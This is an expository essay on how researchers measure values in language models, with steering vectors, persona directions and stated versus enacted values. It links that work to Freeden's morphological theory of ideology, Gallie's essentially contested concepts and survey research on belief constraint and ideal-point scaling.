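# Theories of ideology structure and the measurement of values in language models

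## What it means to measure the values of a language model

The value orientation of a large language model is the stable pattern in what it treats as good, important or justified across many questions and settings. Researchers try to measure it because people take advice from these models on work, money and family, and that advice depends on values even if nobody chose them. Most of the instruments, including attitude questionnaires, opinion polls and voting records, come from the study of people. They usually produce a score, such as a position between left and right. Some scholars of ideology, most notably the political theorist Michael Freeden, instead see a belief system as an arrangement of contested concepts that give one another their meaning. On this view, two people can hold the same positions for quite different reasons, and a score will not show that difference.

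### From predicting text to playing an assistant

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write this as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ) in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of attempts to apply psychological testing to these models. Here xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it and θ stands for the parameters. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

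Developers set the parameters in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of books, articles and websites. This produces a base model, which continues documents. In post-training, developers use example conversations and human judgements of the model's answers to adjust it until it responds like a helpful assistant. A user then writes a prompt, the text the model responds to. A developer can place a system prompt before the user's prompt to give standing instructions, such as a role to play.

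Predicting what people write requires some understanding of them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A base model can continue the story plausibly only if it captures David's motives. The researchers call the characters that a model learns to simulate personas, and they argue that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's values, as it does about David's, but attributing values to the underlying network is more doubtful. The researchers are unsure how complete the account is.

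A chatbot answers questions as a persona, a character or viewpoint that the model takes on by default or in response to a prompt. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that one persona may behave differently across situations, as a person writes formally at work and casually to friends, so long as its values stay consistent. A value orientation needs roughly this kind of stability.

### Directions inside the network

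As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that researchers often use, the list has 3,584 numbers, so each activation is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A direction in this space is a way of changing the numbers in fixed proportions, raising some and lowering others. Many properties of text seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions.

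Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to values. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic human values, among them benevolence, power, security and tradition, in a circle with conflicting values on opposite sides. They collected the model's answers to thousands of real user queries and had another model sort the answers by whether they expressed a given value. They then took the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction for that value.

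Steering means adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes. The new activation is a* = a + αv, where a is the original activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. This tests whether the direction has any effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering raised scores on an English values questionnaire with a six-point scale by an average of 1.86 points across the ten values.

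The same approach works for whole characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, characters such as bards and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators and analysts, which resemble the Assistant, were at the other. Steering the models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to adopt other identities. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own workings could cause the same movement without steering. A model's persona may therefore change somewhat during a long interview about its values.

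### What a model endorses, chooses and knows

People use "the model's values" to mean at least three things: which values its answers endorse when someone asks about them, which values its choices favour when values conflict in a concrete case, and what it can represent about other people's views. These can differ within the same model.

Questionnaires measure which values a model endorses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gave 242 items to 106 models, using about 31.8 million queries, and converted the probabilities of the possible answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. This measures stated values very thoroughly, but more queries alone would not make it a measurement of conduct. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences from revealed ones, which are inferred from people's choices, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to models. It defines a stated preference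 as the principle a model articulates in reply to a general prompt, and a revealed preference as the pattern in its decisions when the scenario is detailed.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the stated and enacted values of ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They measured stated values with a standard questionnaire of 40 short portraits of people. To measure enacted values, they took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and offered the models possible actions, each written to express one of Schwartz's values. The average correlation between stated and enacted values was only 0.32, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. It was 0.41 for the 47 people whose answers the researchers kept, so the gap is not unique to language models.

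All ten models chose almost the same mix of values in the scenarios, with correlations of 0.99 or more, and so did the human group as a whole. Huang and colleagues interpret the agreement among models as a sign that training makes their values converge. Another possibility is that some actions were better advice than others, regardless of which value they represented.

The size of the gap also depends on the answers a researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in dilemmas. The two rankings agreed much better when the abstract comparisons offered "equal preference" and "depends" as options and the researchers counted only the decisive answers. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas offered those options too, the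 correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few firm choices remained. Some of a model's apparent hypocrisy may therefore reflect the lack of a settled preference, which a forced choice hides.

Recognising a value is not the same as preferring it, as *STONIC* (2026) points out. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to pick the action that fitted it, the models succeeded 88.7% of the time, but this does not show that they preferred those values. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to compare base models with their post-trained versions. When asked to answer as individual members of a group, the base models came closer to the real spread of opinion, while the post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between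 groups such as Democrats and Republicans. Yet most of the post-trained models did better when asked to estimate the percentages directly. A model can therefore report what Republicans think fairly accurately and still produce a caricature when answering as one, and neither result shows what the Assistant favours.

Finding a direction for equality inside a network shows that the model represents equality, but whether the Assistant favours it needs separate evidence. Han and colleagues extracted one direction from answers that a model gave by default and another from answers it gave under instructions to prioritise the same value. The two directions overlapped. Removing the shared part from the default direction reduced its average effect on the English questionnaire from 1.86 points to 0.23, though about half of its effect on free-text answers remained. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes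 a similar difficulty with directions for emotions, which are active both when a model attributes the emotion to itself and when it attributes it to someone else.

A value orientation consists of a model's stable endorsements and choices. It does not include the model's knowledge of other people's views, although a poorly designed instrument will measure that too.

### Measuring something nobody can see

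In social science measurement theory, a construct is the abstract thing a researcher wants to measure, such as economic egalitarianism. An indicator is something observable that stands in for it, such as how often a model agrees with proposals to tax wealth. Reliability means consistency, so the score should not change when the answer options are reordered. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. If a model agrees both that taxes on wealth should rise and that they should fall, its score reflects a habit of agreeing and has little to do with equality. Ye and colleagues describe research in which models often agreed with both a questionnaire item and its reverse.

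A test can give perfectly consistent results without measuring the concept it is meant to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an essay on evaluating AI systems, attribute many failures to researchers going straight from a broad idea to a test, without first writing down which version of the idea they mean and how it connects to anything observable. They list ideology among the abstract, often contested concepts that social scientists have learned to handle with more care.

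*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) draws on 227 papers to distinguish values, ideologies and stances. Values are ideals such as freedom and equality. An ideology is the system that organises values into a stable set of ideas shared by a group, and a stance is a position on one particular target, such as border control. But when researchers in language processing try to detect ideology in political text, they typically record a side in a debate, a place between left and right, or a party, which leaves out how the values are organised.

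Measurements taken inside a network run a related risk. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to computing a distance between two representations of text and then naming it after a social concept. The distance mixes the concept with topic, style and length, and if those vary more than the concept does, they dominate the result. Similarly, in two of the three models in which Lu and colleagues mapped roles, the second-largest difference among roles ran roughly from collective to individual. The collective roles include the swarm and the hive, and the individual ones include the teenager and the procrastinator, so it would be misleading to name this difference after the contrast between collectivism and individualism in political theory.

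Nobody has a list of a model's true values to check a score against. Economists face the same problem when they ask people what they would pay for clean air or a protected forest, and *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows one of their solutions, which is to test whether answers change as theory predicts. In a scope test, for instance, people should value a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contains, which can be checked without knowing the correct price of either. A theory of how someone's political concepts fit together can be tested in the same way if it predicts answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

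### The eleventh question

Imagine two models, A and B, that give the same answers to ten policy statements. Both agree that the state should pay for retraining, treat addiction for free, feed schoolchildren and support people who lose their jobs, among other things. Model A supports these policies for the sake of liberty, which it understands as the capacity to act, because someone who is ill, hungry or unschooled can do very little. Model B supports them for the sake of social order, because desperate people make a country hard to govern.

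The eleventh question is whether people should lose their benefits for joining a peaceful but disruptive protest. Model A's answer is no, because the benefits were meant to enable people to act, and protesting is one way of acting. Model B's answer is yes. The models' ten earlier answers matched and didn't reveal this difference, because none of the ten statements required a choice between liberty and order.

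Asking each model for its reasons is a partial remedy. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four small models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They used a set of these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and the estimates correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new pairs. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the most important attribute according to the estimates only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch could come from errors in the estimates, but a stated reason is still another indicator whose reliability and validity have to be established. Unlike the ten policy statements, every pair also contained a real trade-off, without which there would have been little evidence for estimating the weights.

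Researchers could compare models A and B in three ways. A questionnaire score adds up the ten answers and gives both models the same result. It takes little work, is easy to compare across models, and may be enough for many purposes. A probe of internal representations estimates a property such as party or left–right position from a model's activations instead of its answers. It might detect a difference between A and B, but a probe trained to find left and right could just as well give both the same reading, and it might be picking up the models' representations of other people's politics. A description of conceptual structure would record what liberty and order mean in each model, which of them justifies which policies, and which takes priority when they conflict. This requires far more work and judgement, and it assumes that a model's concepts are arranged stably enough to describe. The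 extra effort is justified only if the description predicts a model's answer to an eleventh question better than the questionnaire score does.

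## Interpretive theory: ideologies as arrangements of contested concepts

Describing how someone's political concepts fit together requires explaining how one concept can alter another. *A Map of the Field of Ideological Analysis*, by Leader Maynard, identifies Freeden's account as the most influential in recent work. Freeden published it in 1996 in *Ideologies and Political Theory* and restated it in a 2013 handbook chapter, *The Morphological Analysis of Ideology*. He took the term "morphology" from linguistics and uses it to mean the arrangement of concepts that makes up an ideology. Unlike Marx and Engels, he doesn't use "ideology" to suggest falsehood. People have to simplify to think about politics at all, and an ideology is a shared way of doing so. His theory builds on an older argument about why people never stop disagreeing over words such as democracy and justice.

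### Disputes that no argument can settle

Two people may disagree about whether an artist painted a picture in oils or in tempera. They agree about what "painted in oils" means, so examining the paint can settle the matter. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, examining it won't help, because they have different views of what should count as art. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, used this contrast to introduce a class of concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" about that use. His main examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. He thought these disputes could continue even when the arguments on each side were perfectly respectable, not only when people were muddled or defending their interests.

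Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary sport, something like skittles. Teams bowl all year round, without points, judges or a final, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies mainly on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin, although nobody can bowl with speed alone. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to win over the undecided, which leads them to argue about what good bowling is as well as who is bowling well.

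Five conditions define a concept of this kind. First, applying it credits something with an achievement, so calling a state democratic normally praises it. Second, the achievement has several parts. Third, people can rank those parts differently without absurdity. Fourth, the concept is open, because nobody can say in advance what will count as a good instance in new circumstances. Fifth, each side knows that others contest its use of the concept and has some understanding of their criteria, so it uses the concept, in Gallie's phrase, "both aggressively and defensively".

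Democracy meets these conditions fairly well. For some people it means chiefly that a majority of citizens can choose and remove governments. For others it means that citizens of any race, creed or sex have an equal chance of political office, or that people take a continuous and active part in political life at every level. A society could do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Gallie found only two descriptions of social justice. In the first, people should get what they merit. In the second, people should cooperate to produce the necessities of a worthwhile life and share them among everyone who cooperates.

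A critic could object that the teams in Gallie's sport are playing different games, since one tries to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and that their supporters are confused when they argue over which team are the "champions". Gallie thought this a fair challenge and added two conditions to meet it. All sides must trace their use of the concept back to a common exemplar, such as an admired team of the past or, for democracy, the long tradition of revolts against inequality that includes the French Revolution. It must also be plausible that competition between the sides sustains or improves the original achievement. He admitted that none of his real examples fitted all seven conditions perfectly, and he wondered whether rivalry over the word "democracy" might only make existing conflicts worse. A long-running quarrel over a word therefore isn't enough to show that the concept is essentially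 contested, because sometimes the sides are using one word for two different concepts.

### Core concepts and their neighbours

Gallie analysed these concepts one at a time. Freeden's main addition is that a person's other concepts help explain which version of democracy or justice that person adopts. In *Political Philosophy and Ideology*, Freeden (2018) calls it meaningless to speak of liberty in isolation. A concept's meaning within an ideology depends on how close it is to the other concepts and how much weight each one carries. Freeden also considers tradition and social context, as most historians of ideas do, but the attention to structure is his own.

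Core concepts are the ones an ideology can't lose without becoming something else. Norton (2021), in *Two answers to the question 'What is liberalism?'*, reports that Freeden's list for liberalism includes liberty, rationality, individuality, progress, sociability and the general interest. Socialism's core is the interplay of equality with sociability, well-being and a view of labour as a basic human activity. Adjacent concepts give the core its specific meaning. A liberal who puts markets next to liberty shares a core with one who puts welfare there, but they will want different things from a government. Freeden traces more than a century of disagreement among liberals to the relative weight of markets and welfare.

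Peripheral concepts tie an ideology to particular times, policies and events. They matter least to its coherence, as Neill notes in a summary of the theory, but they change fastest. Core and peripheral concepts also influence each other. Freeden's example is terrorism in Europe. People of very different politics condemn an attack equally strongly. Some then interpret it as an assault by evil individuals and alien cultures, and call for sealed borders and counter-attacks. Others look for social causes and want to help the refugees. People interpret the event through their core concepts, and over time a series of such events can change what those concepts mean to them.

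Two concepts can be neighbours for logical or cultural reasons. They are logically adjacent when nobody can explain one without the other. An account of authority, to use Leader Maynard's example, will almost always need some account of power. Liberty also has logical neighbours. The philosopher Gerald MacCallum proposed in 1967 that every claim about freedom has the form "x is free from y to do or become z", so anyone who applies the concept has to say who is free, what counts as a constraint and what the freedom is for. Freeden would probably call some notion of constraint an ineliminable feature of liberty, meaning one that nearly all speakers happen to share. Logic requires people to answer MacCallum's three questions but doesn't determine their answers.

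Culture narrows the choice through what Freeden calls cultural adjacency, meaning ties between concepts that come from the practices, institutions, theories and beliefs of a particular time and place. These ties need not be logical. Freeden discusses two abortion rulings in which the courts both argued from principle but, because of their countries' histories, linked the idea of a right to different concepts. In 1973 the US Supreme Court based a right to abortion, within limits, on a woman's right to privacy, a natural step for a liberal tradition built around a secure private sphere. (The court overturned that ruling in 2022.) In 1975 West Germany's Constitutional Court, with the Nazi past in mind, put the dignity of unborn life first and called abortion "an act of killing".

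Judges and legislators have to act on some meaning of life, liberty or justice, even though disputes over those meanings never end. Freeden uses the term decontestation for fixing one meaning of a contested concept and treating it as settled. Philosophers do it too. In Freeden's view, John Rawls's statement that justice is the first virtue of social institutions has the same structure as Patrick Henry's "give me liberty or give me death", because both men promote a value in one particular sense and rank it above others. On this account, much of politics is a competition to get the public to take one's own meanings for granted.

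Rival ideologies therefore share most of their vocabulary. As Leader Maynard points out, liberals care to some extent about security, socialists about liberty and conservatives about equality. Freeden compares ideologies to rooms with much the same furniture in different places. In a liberal's room, liberty is in the middle and equality is off to the side. A conservative's room also has some equality, but it may be out of sight.

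### One law and three kinds of liberty

Suppose a town is voting on a law that would close all its shops on Sundays. Nora, Elias and Margaret all say that liberty is their most important political value, and they agree that it involves an absence of constraint.

Nora connects liberty with property and the individual. She believes that a shop belongs to its owner and an hour of work to the person who does it, so a constraint is someone else's order about how to use what is yours. The law would forbid an owner to open her own shop on Sundays and an assistant to sell his own time. An assistant who doesn't want to work on Sundays can turn the job down. He may badly need the wage, which is unfortunate, but in Nora's view nobody is constraining him. Her understanding of liberty therefore requires her to vote against the law.

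Elias votes for the law because he thinks liberty requires it, and he understands liberty alongside equality and welfare. The assistant can't refuse the shift when his rent is due, and Elias considers that as real a constraint as a police order. Because he values equality, Elias asks whose liberty is at stake, since the owner's choice of when to open takes away the assistant's choice of when to rest. His concern for welfare leads him to see the purpose of liberty as health, time with other people and the chance to do something besides work.

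Margaret understands liberty through the neighbouring concepts of order and tradition. She sees free people as members of a settled community who can carry on their way of life under inherited laws and customs. In her view, Sunday rest protects families, congregations and football clubs from commerce. Without a common day off, people could still rest alone, but she doesn't consider that much of a freedom. She too votes for the law in the name of liberty.

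In MacCallum's terms, Nora wants individuals to be free from commands, to use what they own. Elias wants workers to be free from dependence, to live a decent life, and Margaret wants a community to be free from disruption, to keep its customs. All three use the same formula, and the concepts that neighbour freedom in each person's thinking largely explain why they fill it in differently.

Now someone proposes an amendment to exempt shops that the owner runs without employees. Nora supports it because she prefers a partial ban to a total one. Elias supports it because nobody in such a shop depends on an employer. Margaret opposes it because the high street would be open for business on a Sunday, and it makes no difference to her who serves the customers. Elias and Margaret voted the same way on the law, but on the exemption Elias sides with Nora.

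The neighbouring concepts don't determine these votes. Nora might come to see a day of rest as the assistant's property, which would give her a reason to protect it. Elias might worry that owner-run shops would take so much trade that other employers had to open too. Freeden claims that an arrangement makes some meanings of liberty natural and others strained, which is weaker than claiming that the vote can be deduced from it.

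### What a list of positions leaves out

A record of the first vote would put Elias and Margaret in the same column but leave out what liberty means to each of them, which only became clear when the exemption came up.

It would also leave out how a person ranks the concepts. Elias has a friend, Tomas, who understands liberty, equality and welfare exactly as he does but puts welfare first. A further amendment would allow an assistant with savings and other job offers to give up her free Sunday for double pay. Elias accepts this because her choice is a real one, but Tomas rejects it because he thinks she will wear herself out. The two had agreed about everything until this amendment, and they disagree about it only because they rank the same concepts differently.

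Freeden treats the language of rights as a way of ranking goods. A right is always a right to something else, such as life, welfare or property, so the word has very little content by itself. Calling something a right gives it a higher priority. When campaigners stop saying that workers need a day of rest and start saying that they have a right to one, they describe the day in the same way but claim that it should take precedence over other goods.

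The record also omits the ties between concepts. If a report found that hardly anyone in the town still spent Sunday with family, at worship or at a club, Margaret's case for the law would be weaker, because the law was meant to protect that custom. Elias's case would be unaffected. To know which facts would change which person's mind, one would need to know what each of them bases their support for the law on.

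Adding both amendments to the questionnaire would separate all four people, so a defender of questionnaires could fairly reply that the list was just too short. Freeden's theory is consistent with positions carrying information. But somebody has to think of asking about shops without employees, and the reason to ask is a suspicion that liberty might rest on either dependence or custom. The theory is most useful for finding questions that would distinguish people who have agreed so far.

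Much research on ideology does not consider such suspicions. Leader Maynard reports that as many as two-thirds of the uses of "ideology" in American political science defined it mainly by the opposition of liberal and conservative. Work in that tradition does have a notion of structure in Philip Converse's "constraint", which is how well one of a person's beliefs predicts the others. Some researchers also formalise an ideology as a network of concepts, as *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right* (2026) does. But a strong correlation between support for Sunday closing and support for a minimum wage would not show whether people who support both reason like Elias.

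### How an analyst produces the evidence

The evidence for a morphological account comes mostly from close reading. An analyst collects speeches, pamphlets, party programmes and theoretical works, then identifies which concepts recur, what each means in context and what role it plays in the argument. Freeden would add non-textual material, such as parades, public architecture and the body language of border officials.

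Freeden asks what has to hold for an argument to make sense to the people who make it and the people they address, not whether the argument is right. For example, Margaret might say in a speech, "If we lose our Sunday, we lose our freedom." This makes sense if freedom belongs to a community and depends on shared habits, but not if it means doing as one likes with one's property. The analyst then checks whether the same assumption explains her other speeches, whether her allies share it and whether it was already there twenty years ago. A concept is a candidate for the core if the rest of the argument stops making sense without it.

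Freeden calls this interpretation and objects to the word "description", because every account of a political event selects some facts and weighs them. He also accepts that one passage can support several legitimate readings. He says readers of the same pages of Rawls can find an inventive philosopher, an ideologist for a tiny tribe of East Coast academic liberals, or a terrible prose stylist, depending on their interests.

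Work of this kind can show that two groups use one word in different senses, or that a movement has kept its vocabulary but changed what the words mean. It can also find common ground between groups that a left–right scale would put far apart. In *Civilizationism in the European Union beyond the far right*, Graef and Kundnani (2025) observe that far-right and liberal politicians in the EU both speak increasingly of defending European civilisation. They treat this way of thinking as an element in a family of "Europeanisms", some liberal and some far-right. Close reading cannot show how many people share an arrangement of concepts, or whether it affected how anyone voted.

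Scholars regularly use the method. Recent articles in the *Journal of Political Ideologies* apply it to subjects as different as Putinism and the taxation of rising land values. In February 2025 the journal also published Marius Ostrowski's "The Apotheosis of Conceptual Morphology", a 31-page review article on the approach. Scholars have also raised several objections, some serious.

### The analyst's choices

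Freeden places equality outside the core of liberalism. Times Higher Education's *Rooms with shifting views* (1998), a review of his 1996 book, objects that it belongs nearer to the centre. The placement affects how Elias is classified. If equality is part of the liberal core, he is a fairly ordinary liberal, and if it isn't, he may be some way towards socialism. Norton describes a similar difficulty in practice. Two books on the nature of liberalism both used Freeden's work to classify political beliefs, but gave quite different impressions of contemporary liberal thought. The books may have differed because they drew on different thinkers, but selecting those thinkers is also an analyst's choice.

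The best reply is that core concepts are a matter of convention, and conventions leave evidence. For Freeden, even the features of a concept that he calls ineliminable are just the ones that speakers generally share, not a fixed inner nature. Whether someone could drop equality altogether and still be accepted as a liberal by other liberals is a question about usage, and texts provide some evidence about it. That evidence won't always support a single answer, and one reader can't show that another would have found the same core. It would help if several analysts mapped the same texts separately and reported how often they agreed.

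The general claim that ideologies are arrangements of concepts is also very hard to refute. Freeden says that the combinations of concepts within an ideology are constantly changing. So if a prominent liberal stops talking about individuality, an analyst can say that the concept has drifted from the core, that it has taken on a new meaning, or that the speaker is no longer a liberal. It is probably better to think of the theory as a way of looking at political thought than as a hypothesis.

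A map of one particular ideology, by contrast, can be tested, because it implies answers to new questions. An analyst who thinks that Margaret's idea of liberty rests on custom is wrong if she supports the exemption for owner-run shops. Close readings of existing texts seldom run this risk, because the analyst already knows what positions the texts take. But the theory allows an analyst to write down the map first and ask the question afterwards.

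### Doctrines and ordinary minds

Nora, Elias and Margaret are unusually articulate. Most people have never had to explain what they mean by liberty, and some may have no settled arrangement of concepts for an analyst to find. Leader Maynard observes that scholars who study ideologies through their concepts have tended to concentrate on intellectuals and prominent movements, whose writings are more orderly than everyday conversation. Survey researchers have come to see the general public's beliefs as, in M. Kent Jennings's words, "a fractured, fissured ideology", at least on the liberal-conservative dimension. Someone whose beliefs look fractured on that dimension might still have an intelligible arrangement of concepts that it doesn't capture.

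Freeden wants to study ordinary political thinking. He complains that the conventional history of political thought covers about fifty individuals, a sample no social historian could defend. But methods designed for books may not work on other material. *Mediating between macro, meso, and micro morphologies* (2019), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, distinguishes canonical doctrines from the public appeals of competing politicians and from the everyday use of concepts by non-experts, and argues that the methods have to suit the level. The everyday level may be becoming more important to the discipline. According to *The coming realignment of ideology studies*, the field's main journal is receiving fewer of the traditional articles on liberalism, socialism, conservatism and the other large ideologies.

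Grassroots movements are hard for morphological analysis to explain because members of a new movement may settle the meanings of its concepts in meetings and arguments, before there is any doctrine to read. Caciuleanu, in *Ideologies as theoretical models*, calls this first decontestation a blind spot of the method. He proposes treating an ideology as a theoretical model held by an individual, so that analysis can begin with individuals instead of a finished body of doctrine.

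Leader Maynard describes one way to collect evidence at that level, cognitive-affective mapping, which was developed by the philosopher Paul Thagard and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo. Researchers use interviews and surveys to chart how a person's concepts connect and whether the person feels positive, negative or ambivalent about each. The method starts from what ordinary people say, but an interview can create the connections it is meant to record. Somebody who has never connected Sunday trading with liberty may give a plausible connection when an interviewer asks for one, and a different one the following month. Researchers would need a second interview, preferably with a new case, to check whether the connection lasts.

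### Power and rhetoric

Suppose trade unionists who think like Elias and churchgoers who think like Margaret march together behind a banner that reads "Give us back our Sunday". The slogan doesn't specify what Sunday is for or who took it away, and half of the marchers might leave if it did.

Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, two post-Marxist theorists whose work Leader Maynard summarises, call words of this sort empty signifiers. An empty signifier stands for something that a society feels it lacks, such as order or justice, but has no definite content. Political groups compete to present their own programme as the way to supply what is missing, and the winning group's meaning prevails. Laclau and Mouffe also hold that people acquire a political identity partly through what they oppose. On their view, the marchers became a "we" when they found an adversary, perhaps a supermarket chain,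 and an analyst who looked only for a shared concept of liberty would not find one.

Freeden's idea of decontestation is close to this and differs mainly in emphasis. He looks at the content of concepts and how they limit one another, while Laclau and Mouffe look at the struggle that gives the words their content. The historian Quentin Skinner also gives power a larger role than Freeden does. In Skinner's account, the fastest and most radical changes in an ideology follow shifts in power, often after violent conflict, because the winners need new ways to justify their position.

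Alan Finlayson objects that reducing a speech to a diagram of concepts such as liberty, order and tradition leaves out its rhetoric. An ideology has a tone, a favourite audience and its own heroes, such as Margaret Thatcher or Ronald Reagan for their followers. It also has stock arguments that omit a premise because the audience is expected to accept it already. Leader Maynard quotes Finlayson as calling these features "part of what that ideology is".

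Freeden discusses both power and passion, which answers the charge that he ignores power. He holds that whoever controls political language has a directing power over society, and he counts the fury of anti-abortion campaigners and the indignation of liberals at torture as ways of exercising power. But he resists reducing ideologies to power alone. His account covers the power of words much better than the power of those who own the newspapers or command the police. Explaining why one meaning of liberty prevails over another also requires the work of historians and scholars of rhetoric.

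## Survey research on people: how far political beliefs hang together

Survey researchers ask hundreds or thousands of people the same questions and look for answers that tend to go together. This lets them measure how common a way of thinking is, which close reading can't do. If most people who want higher taxes on wealth also want stricter gun laws, something connects the two views, even if the researchers don't yet know what. For sixty years, political scientists have used such surveys to argue about whether ordinary people have political belief systems at all.

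### Constraint

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes bound together by constraint, meaning that knowing one helps an observer predict the others. For example, an American of that time who opposed expanding Social Security probably also opposed federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes. Converse also defined constraint dynamically, as the probability that someone who changes one view will feel compelled to change another.

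Logic explains little of this. Nobody can consistently want more government spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be the ones who insisted most on tax cuts. Converse's explanation was mainly social. A very small number of people combine ideas into a package, which others accept as a natural whole. Most of them learn which ideas go together without learning why. He expected a large majority of Americans to know that Communists were atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain the connection. Surveys mostly record which ideas people hold together, while Freeden's theory is about why those ideas go together.

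To find out how many people used such a package, Converse and his colleagues examined what a national sample said about the parties and candidates in open-ended interviews in 1956. Only about 2.5% relied on an abstract standard such as liberal versus conservative, and another 9% mentioned one but didn't rely on it much. The largest group, 42%, judged the parties by what they did for groups such as farmers or workers. Another 24% credited or blamed them for war, prosperity or a single policy, and 22.5% raised no policy matter at all. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich, yet he felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The share of Americans who think in ideological terms has grown substantially since then, so these figures don't describe voters today.

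People might have well-organised opinions without being able to describe how they are organised. Converse therefore compared how candidates for Congress and the general public answered specific policy questions in 1958. The table gives the average association between answers to different questions, where 0 means none and 1 means complete.

| | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Among domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
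| Among foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between issues and party | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The exception was a pair of questions about Black Americans, one on fair treatment in jobs and housing and the other on school desegregation. The public's answers to them had an association of 0.57, compared with only 0.31 for the candidates' answers to a comparable pair. Converse thought that many members of the public answered both questions according to their feelings about the group, whereas candidates also weighed abstract matters such as the role of the federal government. The constraint measured in a survey therefore depends on which questions are included.

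Converse acknowledged that averages like these can't reveal the structure of one individual's beliefs. People outside politics might each have organized their beliefs in their own way, but then their answers should have stayed the same over time. When interviewers went back after about two years, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side on a typical issue, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. He estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side. He concluded that many people had no stable opinions for an ideology to organize.

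### Separating opinion from noise

Unstable answers could also mean that the questions measure people's views poorly. Someone may have a settled view of the government's role in the economy and still misread a question about it or answer carelessly. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argued that much of the apparent incoherence of American voters was measurement error of this kind, and that averaging answers to many questions on the same broad area removes most of it.

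Suppose any two questions about the economy correlate at only 0.3 because each answer is mostly noise. The reliability of an average of k such questions, meaning the share of its variance that isn't noise, is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single questions. One question has a reliability of 0.3, and an average of 20 has a reliability of 0.90. Noise also weakens correlations between topics. If people's true economic and moral views correlate at 0.5, and questions on both topics are equally noisy, a single question on each would correlate at 0.15, while two 20-question averages would correlate at 0.45.

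Using averages of this sort, Ansolabehere and colleagues found that issue preferences could be nearly as stable as party identification and predict votes nearly as well. But an average keeps only what the questions have in common. If a woman has a firm view about rent control that doesn't fit her other economic views, averaging treats it the same way as a mistake in filling out the survey.

### Ideal points and NOMINATE

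A more elaborate way to summarise many answers is to estimate an ideal point, the position on one or more dimensions that best accounts for a person's votes or answers. The researcher assumes that the chance of a yes depends on the person's position and on the question. A common version is P(yes) = Λ(β(x − α)), where x is the person's ideal point, α is the position of someone equally likely to say yes or no, β is how sharply the question divides people, and Λ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, legislators at −1, 0 and 1 would vote yes with probabilities of about 5%, 27% and 73%. A computer starts with guesses for each person's x and each question's α and β, then adjusts them to make the actual votes as probable as possible.

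The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known method of this kind, NOMINATE, for the US Congress. It uses a somewhat different curve, based on each legislator's distance from the two possible outcomes of a vote. The data are almost all recorded votes since the First Congress, excluding those in which the losing side had less than 2.5%. The method does not use the content of the bills. *About the project*, a page on Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, describes the main dimension through most of American history as liberal versus conservative. In some periods a second dimension captures divisions within the parties over matters such as slavery, currency and civil rights.

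A model with one dimension predicts votes well. According to a summary by Heidenreich, the original 1985 version correctly predicted 78.9% of individual votes in the House of 1957–58 and between 80% and 83% in the Senate in each year from 1979 to 1982. For comparison, if the winning side averages 65% of the vote, always guessing that a legislator will vote with the winners is right 65% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time makes 20 errors per 100 votes instead of 35, a reduction of about 43%.

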